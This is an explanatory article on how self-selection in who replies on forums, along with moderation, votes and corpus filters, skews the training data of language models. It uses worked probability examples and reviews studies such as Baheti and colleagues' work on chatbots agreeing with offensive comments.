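Zadrozny tested it by making records of people under 30 nine times as likely as those of older people to enter the training data. Age was one of the inputs, so the programs could use it. With logistic regression, which estimates p(y | x) directly, the harm from the skewed data shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which assumes the inputs are unrelated once the label is known, the error rate on skewed data rose instead.

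A language model also estimates what comes next directly from what came before, so it is more like logistic regression in this respect. If replying depended only on the post, the main problem would be too few examples for posts that attract few replies, and the model would learn nothing about how people would answer a post that nobody answered.

Zadrozny's result requires x to include every variable that affects selection. On a forum it rarely will. Suppose half the readers of a post are confident and half are hesitant. Confident readers reply with probability 0.09 and hesitant readers with probability 0.01, whatever they would say. If they do write a reply, 80% of confident readers and 20% of hesitant ones give a blunt verdict. Half of all readers would therefore be blunt. But 90% of the replies come from confident readers, so the blunt share of the thread is

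0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Nobody in this example decides whether to post on the basis of how blunt the reply would be. The thread is still too blunt because the trait that leads people to post also affects how they write. If u stands for the unrecorded trait, the propensity for a given reply is an average over the people who would write it:

P(R = 1 | x, y) = Σ P(R = 1 | x, u) × P(u | x, y), summed over u

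This comes to 7.4% for blunt replies and 2.6% for the others. If each reader's confidence were part of x, the two propensities would be equal within each group and the replies would be missing at random again. An unrecorded trait causes no bias if it is unrelated to what people say. For example, owning a good keyboard may make someone more likely to reply to a question about washing machines, but it probably doesn't change their opinion of the machines.

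### People who post more than once

The formula counts each reader at most once per post. A corpus counts comments, and some people post several in the same thread. If m(x, y) is the average number of comments from people who post and whose answer is y, then each answer's share of the comments is proportional to

p(y | x) × P(R = 1 | x, y) × m(x, y)

*Size bias for one and all* (2013) gives the general rule that applying two weightings in succession is the same as weighting once by their product.

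The second weighting can undo the first or make it worse. In the 1,000-reader example, suppose that people with the right answer post it once and leave, while people with a wrong answer post three comments each because they keep defending it. Anyone who doesn't know says so once. The thread then has 20 comments that give the right answer, 45 that give a wrong one and 1.2 that admit ignorance. Correct answers fall from 55% of the people who reply to 30% of the comments. The follow-up comments respond to a longer thread, so a model that uses the context need not treat them all as new answers to the original question, but each is still a training example of how somebody with a wrong answer writes.

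Statisticians call weighting by quantity "size bias". *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) illustrates it with students who are asked how many people sat at their lunch table. Four students can report a table of four, but only one can report a table of one, so the average answer is larger than the average table. In another example, researchers dial random telephone numbers and ask each household how many lines it has. They never reach households with no line, just as a corpus never includes lurkers, who post nothing to collect.

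The same weighting applies to people who post in many threads, if the question is what people are like rather than how they answer one post. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, the most active participant was 0.2% of the people but wrote about 2% of the comments. A model trained on those discussions would therefore get about ten times as much text in this person's style as it would if everyone had written the same amount.

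### A model that always has to answer

In the example, about 964 of the 1,000 readers post nothing. For the 600 who don't know the answer, silence is sensible and doesn't harm the person who asked.

A chatbot doesn't normally have this option, because it replies to whatever the user types. It is like the people in Kim and colleagues' survey, who had to write a comment even if they would otherwise have scrolled past the post. If someone picked one of the 1,000 readers at random and insisted on an answer, the chance of hearing "I don't know" would be 60%. A model that had learned the thread perfectly would say it 3.3% of the time. The model has learned how people answer once they have decided they have something worth posting, but it has to answer questions where no one has made that decision.

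A corpus contains a little evidence of silence, because threads end and some posts get no replies. A pretrained model can learn from this to predict where a discussion stops. But the end of a thread looks the same whether the remaining readers didn't know the answer, were bored, or were satisfied with the existing answers.

A model wouldn't necessarily be more useful if it answered like a random reader. A model that had learned the thread and always gave its single most likely reply would get this question right every time, while one that had learned the readers' answers would always say it didn't know. But the first model's success depends on knowledgeable people being keen to post. If only 20 of the readers knew the answer and the other 80 were among those who didn't, the thread would contain about 4 correct replies and 15 wrong ones. If the wrong replies agreed with one another, the model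 would then give a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large corpora often contain many factual errors, which pretrained models may replicate.

### Why a larger corpus does not remove the bias

More data usually makes an estimate more accurate, and pretraining corpora are enormous. Meng derived an exact identity that shows why size doesn't help much here. Let N be the number of people in a population and n the number whose answers appear in the data. For any quantity, the average in the data minus the average in the population is

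error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, which measures how much people differ. The middle term depends on the fraction of the population in the data. The first term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, the correlation in the population between being recorded and the quantity being measured. It is zero if people's chances of appearing are unrelated to their answers. If people with high values are less likely to appear, ρ is negative and the average in the data is too low.

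In the example, let the quantity be 1 for a reader who would say "I don't know" and 0 for anyone else. The average is 0.6 among the readers and 0.033 in the thread, so the error is −0.567. With 36.2 expected replies from 1,000 readers, the middle term is √(963.8 / 36.2), or about 5.16, and σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. The correlation is therefore

ρ = −0.567 / (5.16 × 0.49) ≈ −0.22

A correlation of −0.22 is nearly as strong as it can be when so few people reply. If none of the 600 posted and everyone else wrote the same total number of replies, ρ would still be only about −0.24. Someone who read the whole thread would misjudge the share of ignorant readers by 57 percentage points. That is worse than asking one reader chosen at random and guessing from the answer that either everyone or nobody was ignorant, which would be wrong by 48 points on average.

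Now suppose a corpus contains a thousand threads like this one, with a million readers in all. Both N and n are a thousand times larger, so their ratio doesn't change. ρ and σ don't change either, so the error is still −0.567. Only the random variation shrinks. With 36 replies, the usual 95% margin of error around the 3.3% estimate is about 6 percentage points. With 36,200 replies, it is about 0.2 points, so the estimate looks very precise but is still far from the true 60%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

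Meng also compares the error with the standard error of a random sample of the same size, which is roughly how far such a sample's estimate would typically be from the true value. The error divided by the standard error is ρ√(N − 1), so for a given correlation ρ, the ratio grows with the population size N. The error is about 7 standard errors for one thread and about 224 for a thousand threads.

Much weaker correlations also matter. Meng compared the 2016 US presidential election result with a large survey and estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

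A dataset that covered nearly the whole population would have little error, because the middle term shrinks to zero as n approaches N, but forums come nowhere near that coverage. Making a forum busier wouldn't necessarily help. If everyone in the example were twice as likely to reply, the middle term would fall from 5.16 to about 3.58, but ρ would strengthen from −0.22 to −0.32 and the error would stay the same. For the error to shrink, the quiet readers would have to become more likely to reply relative to everyone else. Alternatively, someone who knew the propensities could weight each reply by one divided by its propensity, which is called inverse propensity weighting.

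Researchers cannot calculate the propensities or ρ from the thread alone. Meng needed the election result to calculate ρ. Without such a result, researchers need other information about the people who stayed silent, which a response instrument can sometimes provide.

### Associations that exist only in the corpus

Selection can also make two unrelated things appear connected. Suppose 20% of a forum's readers are experts, 20% are in a bad mood, and experts are just as likely as anyone else to be in a bad mood. Readers who are experts, in a bad mood or both reply with probability 0.1, and the rest reply with probability 0.01.

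| Reader | Readers | Reply propensity | Expected replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, bad mood | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Expert, good mood | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Not an expert, bad mood | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Not an expert, good mood | 640 | 0.01 | 6.4 |

In the thread, 20% of experts are in a bad mood, compared with 71% of everyone else. A model trained on many such threads would learn that ignorant people are angry. The association arises because non-experts mostly need another reason to post, which in this example is a bad mood.

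In a causal diagram, a common effect of two causes is called a collider because the two arrows meet there. Here the collider is the decision to reply, and its causes are expertise and mood. Looking only at people who replied makes expertise and mood dependent on each other, unless the probability of replying is one factor for expertise multiplied by another for mood. For example, if being an expert made people ten times as likely to reply whatever their mood, expertise and mood would remain unrelated in the thread.

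In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) looked for associations of this kind in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that learn by filling in missing words and were both trained on Wikipedia. A person born in 1801 was about as likely to be female as a person born in 2001, but people born in 1801 who have a Wikipedia biography are much more likely to be men, since women then had less access to the resources that lead to fame. One test changed the year in sentences with the pronoun missing, such as one saying that somebody "was a teenager, in 1953". The models tended to give female pronouns more probability as the year got later, with a correlation above 0.75.

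In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) repeated the test with more sentences and with two sizes of each model. The larger models did not clearly tend to do better or worse than the smaller ones. All of these models are small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's largest ones.

The first paper also tested the names of Reddit forums, which is closer to the question of who replies. McMilin ranked the names by the share of commenters who said they were women and checked whether the models' choice of pronoun followed the ranking. RoBERTa's choices followed it much more strongly than BERT's, whose coefficients were between a fifth and a tenth as large. RoBERTa had trained on web pages linked from Reddit and BERT had not, which fits the idea that RoBERTa picked up the association from text that Reddit users had selected. But RoBERTa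 had also trained on other text that BERT had not, and not all the forum names were neutral. McMilin calls for more robust testing.

These experiments suggest that models can learn associations created by selection. They don't show that self-selection in replying creates such associations, because the Wikipedia result concerns who gets written about, and RoBERTa's Reddit-derived training data contained pages that Reddit users had linked to, not their comments. McMilin also draws on a proof that in the MNAR case, where selection still depends on y after accounting for x, the true relationship between x and y can't be recovered from selected data alone.

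### Many kinds of replier

The formula gives the mix of replies to a post, but the model is not a single average replier. Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can simulate many people and uses the context to infer which of them is speaking. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a context-dependent "mixture of voices".

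Kang and colleagues write this as an equation. Let z stand for everything about a speaker that affects what they say, such as their beliefs and mood. To predict a reply, the model in effect averages over the speakers who might be writing. With R added to their equation, it becomes

p(y | x, R = 1) = Σ P(z | x, R = 1) × p(y | x, z, R = 1), summed over z

Self-selection changes how often each kind of speaker appears in the data, and it can also change what that kind of speaker seems to say.

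In the example of the confident and hesitant readers, self-selection changes only how often each group appears. Hesitant people are half of the readers but write a tenth of the replies. Those replies are typical of them, so a model can correctly learn that hesitant people are blunt 20% of the time. If the context shows that the speaker is hesitant, perhaps because an earlier comment by the same person is full of apologies, the model can predict that person well. Kang and colleagues found that a short sample of someone's conversation is enough to steer a pretrained model towards that person. The skew remains when the context gives no clue about the speaker, because the model then predicts as if nine repliers in ten are confident, which is correct on a forum.

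Context helps less when whether people stay silent depends on what they would have said. Suppose hesitant people post only when they are sure of an answer. Their comments would make them look better informed than they are, and a model that identified a speaker as hesitant would still predict too few admissions of ignorance. More of their comments would not correct this, because they would have posted those only when sure, too. The model might learn something about their doubts from other text such as diaries, interviews and novels, if it connected the doubtful people there with the ones who post on forums.

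## What else decides which replies reach a training corpus?

Many replies never become training data. If one of the forty people in the washing machine thread recommends a repair, a moderator may delete the reply, other users may vote it down, or the site may bar outsiders from copying its pages. If a developer obtains the thread, software may still discard it as duplicate, badly written or offensive. Each stage can change the mix of replies, so a skew in the corpus may have little to do with who chose to reply.

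### How the stages combine

Let K be 1 if a posted reply survives every later stage and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that a reader's reply reaches the corpus is

P(R = 1, K = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x, y) × P(K = 1 | x, y, R = 1)

The last factor is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, each calculated among the replies that survived the earlier stages. That condition matters because different filters often discard the same text. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored 322 million web documents on factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and kept those above the median on all three. 16% of the documents survived, compared with the 12.5% expected if the scores had been unrelated.

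The table follows a hypothetical thread with 1,000 readers, 100 of whom would write something hostile if they replied. Hostile readers reply with probability 0.12 and civil readers with probability 0.04. Two developers build corpora in different ways.

| Stage | Hostile replies | Civil replies | Hostile share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What all the readers would write | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| What people post | 12 | 36 | 25% |
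| Corpus A: moderators delete half the hostile replies | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| Corpus A: a toxicity filter removes a third of the rest | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Corpus B: a vote threshold keeps half the hostile replies and a quarter of the civil ones | 6 | 9 | 40% |

Corpus A contains the same share of hostile replies as it would if every reader had replied, although hostile readers were three times as likely to post. In corpus B, the votes make the skew worse. But corpus B would also be 40% hostile if everyone were equally likely to reply and the vote threshold kept hostile replies six times as often as civil ones. Someone who has only the corpus can't tell which of these processes produced it.

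Even in corpus A, only the share of hostile replies is back to normal. The 36 civil replies still come from people who chose to post, and they may be more confident or better informed than the civil readers who didn't.

### Moderators, voters and permission to copy

*FlexOlmo* (2025), which describes an open language model, details how the model's developers selected forum text. They started with an archive of Reddit that ran to March 2023 and paired each post with only one comment, the direct reply that scored highest in users' votes. They discarded deleted and removed content, anything marked as adult, posts from 26,123 banned or adult forums, likely bots and duplicates. They then searched for text related to the questions in MMLU, an exam-style test of models' knowledge, and used the results to choose 151 forums on academic subjects.

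The one-comment rule would remove 39 of the 40 replies about the washing machine. If votes usually go to the most common opinion, a model trained on many such threads would learn to recommend a repair almost every time, even though only 60% of the people who replied did so. Votes could also make the corpus more accurate if voters recognise correct answers, but in either case a reply of "I'm not sure" would rarely get the most votes.

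Some of these rules could make the corpus less hostile and others more. Dropping removed comments works against the pattern Kim and colleagues found, in which the people keenest to comment wrote the most toxic comments. Selecting by votes could reinforce that pattern, because toxic comments can attract likes. We can't tell from the rules alone which effect is larger.

Early replies also have longer to collect votes, so if confident people answer sooner, a vote threshold will favour confident replies even when voters have no preference for confidence. To reduce the advantage of posting early, *LitBench* (2025), a test of creative writing built from users' votes on stories, compares two stories only if the more popular one appeared later.

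Moderation can distort vote counts too. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), researchers collected comments from a Reddit short-story forum and sorted them by score. Many of the low-scoring "stories" were moderators' standard removal notices. The researchers deleted 1,957 entries that announced a removal, all from the low-scoring group.

Site owners and developers can also exclude whole forums. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that Common Crawl, an organisation that copies much of the public web, leaves out paywalled pages and sites that opt out, for instance through a robots.txt file. They left Reddit out of their own corpus, built for a Dutch language model, because Reddit's text may contain many discriminatory or offensive opinions. They mostly chose heavily curated and moderated sources instead.

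Excluding a forum changes which communities the model learns from, but not the mix of replies within the threads that remain. If one forum is blunter than the rest, leaving it out makes the whole corpus gentler without anyone judging individual replies.

### What happens to forum pages in a recent open corpus

Open corpora no longer always include a separate collection of Reddit comments. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources of the corpus for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They include five collections from an older corpus, Dolma, but not Dolma's Reddit collection. Forum threads can still enter such a corpus as ordinary web pages.

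*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the institute's next models, reports how many web documents survived each stage:

| Stage | Web documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
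| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about one document in 80 reached the final mix. With so many removed, a small difference in how often two kinds of forum page pass each stage could add up to a large difference in how often they reach the final mix.

These stages mostly act on whole pages. If a page holds an entire thread, a filter that rejects it for a few hostile comments also removes the polite ones, and a short "no idea" stays if the page does. Short replies are more likely to be removed when a corpus stores each comment separately. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions rather than a training corpus, dropped every record of fewer than 15 words. This removed 10.5% of the records, including some that were on topic. A rule like that would delete nearly every plain "I don't know". Removing exact duplicates would have a similar effect, because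 it would reduce a thousand identical comments to one.

The Olmo 3 developers then scored the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a program trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples included conversations with chatbots and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Self-selection therefore affects this corpus twice, because people chose whether to write the replies on each page, and the classifier's standard comes partly from other people who chose to answer questions.

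A high-scoring page can appear in the corpus more than once. In one example of their method, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times each. A reply on one of those top pages then counts seven times as much in training as a reply on a page included once.

Forum text also reaches Olmo 3 in rewritten form. The developers took posts and comments from academic forums on Reddit and had another model, GPT-4o mini, turn them into multiple-choice questions and answers. This material makes up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the second stage of training. Rewriting probably keeps much of what repliers knew but removes most of their bluntness, humour and hesitation. Self-selection could still affect which facts the model learns from this material, but it would affect the model's writing style much less.

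### Whose writing quality filters keep

Early quality filters favored text that resembled a few respected sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The filter uses words and short phrases to estimate whether a text is closer to a random web page or to Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

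The filter gave higher scores to schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas, though the individual effects were small. With other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, all the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it did not recognise accuracy either.

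Style and length affected the score more than a school's location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Forum replies tend to be short and personal, so this kind of filter would probably have given many of them low scores, whoever wrote them. Gururangan and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to social media.

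In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied more kinds of writer. They collected 10.3 million websites on which the owners described themselves, took a random page from each, and ran ten filters from earlier language models on those pages. Five filters judged quality, using either statistical models or fixed rules based on features such as length and repetition. A sixth used a different method to compare pages with Wikipedia, and the other four checked that the text was English.

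One of the quality filters gave higher scores to pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. Lucy and colleagues found that its top-scoring 10% of all pages included 43% of the pages from game developers' sites, while its bottom 10% included 31% of home inspectors' pages. The scores seem to have depended largely on subject matter. Unexpectedly for the researchers, most filters removed fewer pages by individuals than by organisations, so amateur writing isn't always at a disadvantage. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and note that developers combine them in practice.

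Newer filters also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested FineWeb-Edu, a filter meant to find educational text, by scoring web documents before and after rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. A forum reply with sound advice could presumably score lower because of its chatty tone.

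Newer filters also differ in how they treat forums and comment sections. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus by topic and format and compared FineWeb-Edu with the filter from DCLM, another open project, whose approach Olmo 3 largely follows. Both filters raised the share of question-and-answer forums, but DCLM's kept far more comment sections. A model trained on its output would therefore learn more from people who react to articles, who may be quite different from those who answer questions.

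Wettig and colleagues also tested whether the filters did more than change the balance of topics and formats. They matched each filter's balance but picked pages at random within every category. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit on tests of the trained models, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. The DCLM filter's benefit seems to depend more on which pages it keeps within a category, so it is more likely to alter the mix of replies to similar questions, as well as the number of forum pages.

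### Toxicity filters and dialect

A toxicity filter could offset the self-selection of hostile people, but only to the extent that it recognises hostility. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how filters treat African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in *Data Caricatures*. They searched 12 open corpora with a program that estimates which variety a text is in. In one, RedPajama, it labelled only 0.007% of documents as African American Language.

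A crude filter can remove a much larger share of one dialect than of the corpus as a whole. The developers of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned terms. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The same step cut the number of documents labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

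Deas and colleagues then tested 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than the variety of English associated with white Americans. But the dialect labels are unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample of C4 texts labelled as African American Language and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the gap in removal rates may therefore have little to do with dialect.

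If the pattern holds for forum replies, a filter that reduces hostility to its level among readers could also remove polite replies by Black users. A developer who checked only the corpus's average toxicity would miss this.

### Treating curation as a causal intervention

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, propose studying choices about training data the way medical researchers study treatments. The "treatment" is the share of the corpus from each source, and the outcome is the trained model's performance. Because training a large model on every possible mixture would cost too much, they suggest learning to predict performance from the mixture.

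The Olmo 3 developers train many small models on different data mixtures, measure how well each predicts the right answers to test questions, and use the results to choose a mixture for the full-sized model. The same method could show how filtering affects a model's dispositions. For example, researchers could train small models with and without a vote threshold and count how often each admits ignorance. The difference would be the threshold's effect, at least in small models.

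To cover replying as well, the proposal would need to separate the reader's decision to reply (R) from what happens to the reply afterwards (K). Frauen and colleagues discuss data that are missing not at random when they cover the human ratings that developers use in post-training, but they don't apply the idea to people who read a forum without replying.

Developers can also change K in a way they can't change R. They can switch off a filter, recover the text it discarded and train again, but they can't make the silent readers of an old thread answer. Changing the mixture only reweights existing replies, so it can't show which of the two crowds wrote the washing machine thread.

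Frauen and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data and stated assumptions are enough to determine a single answer. A response instrument, such as a coupon for replying offered to randomly chosen readers of new threads, could supply some of the missing information. If researchers also ran the extra replies through the same moderation, votes and filters as the rest, they could estimate how much each stage adds to or reduces the final skew.

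## Do models trained on forum replies copy the skew?

Researchers can test whether a model behaves like the people whose replies survived moderation and filtering by giving it the start of a thread and comparing its reply with the ones people posted. They don't need to know anything about silent readers to do this. It is harder to show that self-selection affected what the model learned, because that requires evidence that silent readers would have replied differently to the same post, and that the model follows the people who did reply. Many studies have found that models imitate posted replies, though imperfectly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model would behave differently if silent readers had replied.

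### Agreement with offensive comments

The idea that models could learn bad habits because some people don't reply goes back at least to *Just Say No* (2021), by Baheti, Sap and colleagues, a study of how people and chatbots respond to offensive comments on Reddit. The researchers gathered 2,000 threads from May to October 2019, half from anywhere on the site and half from forums known for offensive content. Because most comments are harmless, they picked only half of the threads at random and chose the rest from threads whose last comment a program rated as probably offensive.

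Two models then wrote a reply to each thread: DialoGPT, a small chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit comment threads, and GPT-3, a far larger pretrained model. Five crowd workers read each thread and judged whether each comment was offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it, disagreed with them or was neutral.

People agreed in 41.62% of their replies to offensive comments and 12.89% of their replies to safe (non-offensive) comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, which is the same pattern in a weaker form.

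DialoGPT's developers tried to prevent offensive behaviour by removing threads that contained offensive phrases from its training data. This seems to have reduced its swearing. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies. But the model still agreed more with offensive comments, which a reply can do without profanity.

Baheti and colleagues also trained programs on the crowd workers' labels and ran them on 5 million Reddit threads. In each of the six months covered, users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

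To explain the pattern, Baheti and colleagues suggest "the hesitancy of Reddit users to engage with offensive comments unless they agree". If so, the replies are missing not at random (MNAR). The researchers did not test this hypothesis, and they had no information about people who read an offensive comment and did not reply.

### How strong the reluctance would have to be

The selection formula shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose readers are as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, and replies to safe comments give a fair picture of what readers think. Then 12.89% of the people who read an offensive comment agree with it, but 41.62% of those who reply do. Dividing the odds of agreement among repliers by the odds among readers gives

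(0.4162 / 0.5838) / (0.1289 / 0.8711) ≈ 4.8

Someone who agrees with an offensive comment would therefore have to be about 4.8 times as likely to reply as someone who doesn't. For example, if 1,000 people read the comment, 129 would agree with it. If 4.8% of those 129 people reply and 1% of the other 871 do, the comment gets about six replies that agree and nine that don't.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Readers may well agree with offensive comments less often than with safe ones, in which case the difference in reply rates would have to be larger. If they agree more often, it could be smaller.

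| Share of readers who agree with the offensive comment | How many times as likely they must be to reply |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 13.5 |
| 12.9% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 41.6% | 1 (no self-selection) |

Replies to safe comments are probably self-selected too. A Reddit user who agrees with a comment can just upvote it, while someone who disagrees has more reason to write. If people who agree with a safe comment were half as likely to reply as people who don't, about 23% of readers would agree with it. If the same share of readers agreed with offensive comments, those readers would need to be only 2.4 times as likely to reply as the rest to account for the observed replies.

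A ratio of 4.8 isn't absurd, but there is some evidence that disagreement encourages people to comment. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, among participants who commented, those who felt further from their group's opinions wrote more. However, that experiment had few offensive comments, and people may be willing to argue about tax policy but unwilling to reply to insults.

### Like-minded communities and moderation

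People who reply to an offensive comment might also agree with it because most of its readers do. Half of the 2,000 threads came from forums known for offensive content, and people who dislike a forum's views may never visit. In that case, the skew comes from who visits the forum, and the readers who didn't reply would have agreed too. Comparing offensive and safe comments within one forum wouldn't show which explanation is right, because members can share a contempt for outsiders and still argue about everything else.

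A model can pick up the views of a community. For *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024), He, Chu and colleagues used comments from five political and three diet forums on Reddit to train a separate version of a model for each forum. These versions matched their forum's views better than a model that was only told which forum to imitate. But another model, GPT-4o, inferred those views from the comments for both training and evaluation, so people who read without commenting influenced neither. The paper lists nonresponse and self-selection among the weaknesses of surveys, but its own method has the same weaknesses.

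Moderation could produce the pattern in at least two ways. Moderators of a partisan forum may delete objections to an offensive comment and leave the replies that agree with it. Elsewhere, offensive comments that anger readers are more likely to be reported and deleted, so those that remain are disproportionately ones their readers liked. Either could create the skew even if people who agree and people who disagree were equally likely to reply. Baheti and colleagues did not test for this. They also limited comments to 50 words, which would remove more disagreement than agreement if people need more space to disagree than to agree.

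### How reliable the labels are

The crowd workers often disagreed about whether a reply agreed with an earlier comment. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures consistency on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.22 for this question and 0.42 for offensiveness. Pairs of workers gave the same answer about agreement 85.1% of the time, but most replies were neutral, so their answers would often have matched by chance.

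Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five workers thought it did. This rule can exaggerate a difference. Suppose all replies are equally ambiguous and each worker decides independently. If a worker sees agreement in 13% of replies to safe comments and 27% of replies to offensive ones, the rule labels about 13% and 41% as agreeing, so a twofold difference in individual judgements becomes a threefold difference in the labels.

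Real replies vary in how ambiguous they are. When one trained annotator labelled 40 threads, the crowd's final labels for agreement closely matched the annotator's, with an F1 score of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). But 40 threads is a small sample. The crowd workers also had instructions to count descriptions of offensive anecdotes as indirect agreement, which would probably raise the agreement figure for offensive comments more than for safe ones.

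Workers would make any such error on the models' replies too. If they tend to mistake hostile answers to offensive comments for agreement, people's and models' replies will look alike for a reason that has little to do with imitation.

The analysis of 5 million threads doesn't remove this worry, because the program that judged agreement was trained on the same labels. It was also not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.41 for spotting agreement between a comment and the next one. The researchers used only its more confident judgements, which excluded about 27% of replies to offensive comments and 9% of replies to safe ones.

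*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows that errors like these can create a false pattern. Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, the model Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it or a similar word at least four times. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so discussions became more toxic as they went on by Haiku's labels, but slightly less toxic by the human raters' labels. A program that mistook hostility for agreement could distort the Reddit result in a similar way.

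The human ratings that Yue analysed support part of the Reddit finding. Replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. Hostile readers may be the ones who choose to answer hostile comments, but ordinary readers may also reply with hostility, as some did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### Attempts to reduce the agreement

Baheti and colleagues tried two ways to make DialoGPT less offensive and less inclined to agree with offensive comments. One was to train it further on replies that their programs had classed as both inoffensive and neutral. The other was to label each training reply with a tag at the start, then ask the model for replies tagged "safe" and "neutral". For comparison, they included Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comment threads and then on a few thousand polite conversations. Human judges assessed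 the models' replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

| Model | Replies that agreed | Replies that were offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DialoGPT, original | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, trained further on inoffensive, neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, trained with tags | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 13.6% |

Further training on selected replies cut agreement by about a fifth and offensive replies by 29%. The tags made little difference to agreement. Blender was the least offensive but agreed the most, often starting replies with phrases such as "I know, right?"

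Selecting training replies only for politeness seems to have made a model agree with offensive comments more often. In a separate test on 500 threads, scored by the researchers' programs, a version of DialoGPT trained further on inoffensive replies of any stance wrote fewer offensive replies than the original (16.0% instead of 29.6%). But the share of replies that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Filtering a corpus for tone may therefore leave a skew in opinion unchanged or make it worse.

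These experiments are better evidence of imitation than the original comparison, because the researchers changed the replies a model learned from and its behaviour changed. But the researchers selected those replies themselves, so the results make it plausible that readers' self-selection has a similar effect, but don't show that it does or how large the effect is.

### Newer models

DialoGPT and GPT-3 are now outdated. In the Reddit study, about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies and an eighth of GPT-3's did not make sense in context. Current pretrained models write much more convincing replies, but researchers have rarely tested how often these models agree with offensive comments.

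The broadest comparison with real replies is probably *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), by Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues. They had nine open models imitate particular users in replies to posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum. Four of the models were only pretrained, and the rest had also been post-trained. A program then classified replies as written by a model or by the user. When the models were given only a description of the user, the program was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pretrained models' replies were generally harder to detect, and giving models examples of the user's writing also made detection harder.

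Toxicity remained one of the best ways to tell which replies came from a model, although the analysis doesn't show whether the models were too toxic or not toxic enough. The people in the comparison also posted often. The X sample, for instance, consisted of 250 users with at least 20 replies each in the test data. As with the test by Kang and colleagues, even a perfect score would provide no evidence about people who read without posting.

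Simulations of whole threads mostly use models that have gone through post-training, and these tend to be nicer than real forum users. People who read threads generated for *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) often said that the supposed Reddit users were too polite and agreed with one another too much. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. In its example, real people discussing a streaming service suggest workarounds, and one complains that freeloaders are pushing up the price. The simulated users mostly repeat that the app is "being weird". *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared AI and human comments on 120 Reddit posts and found average toxicity of about 0.03 for the AI comments and 0.10 for the human ones.

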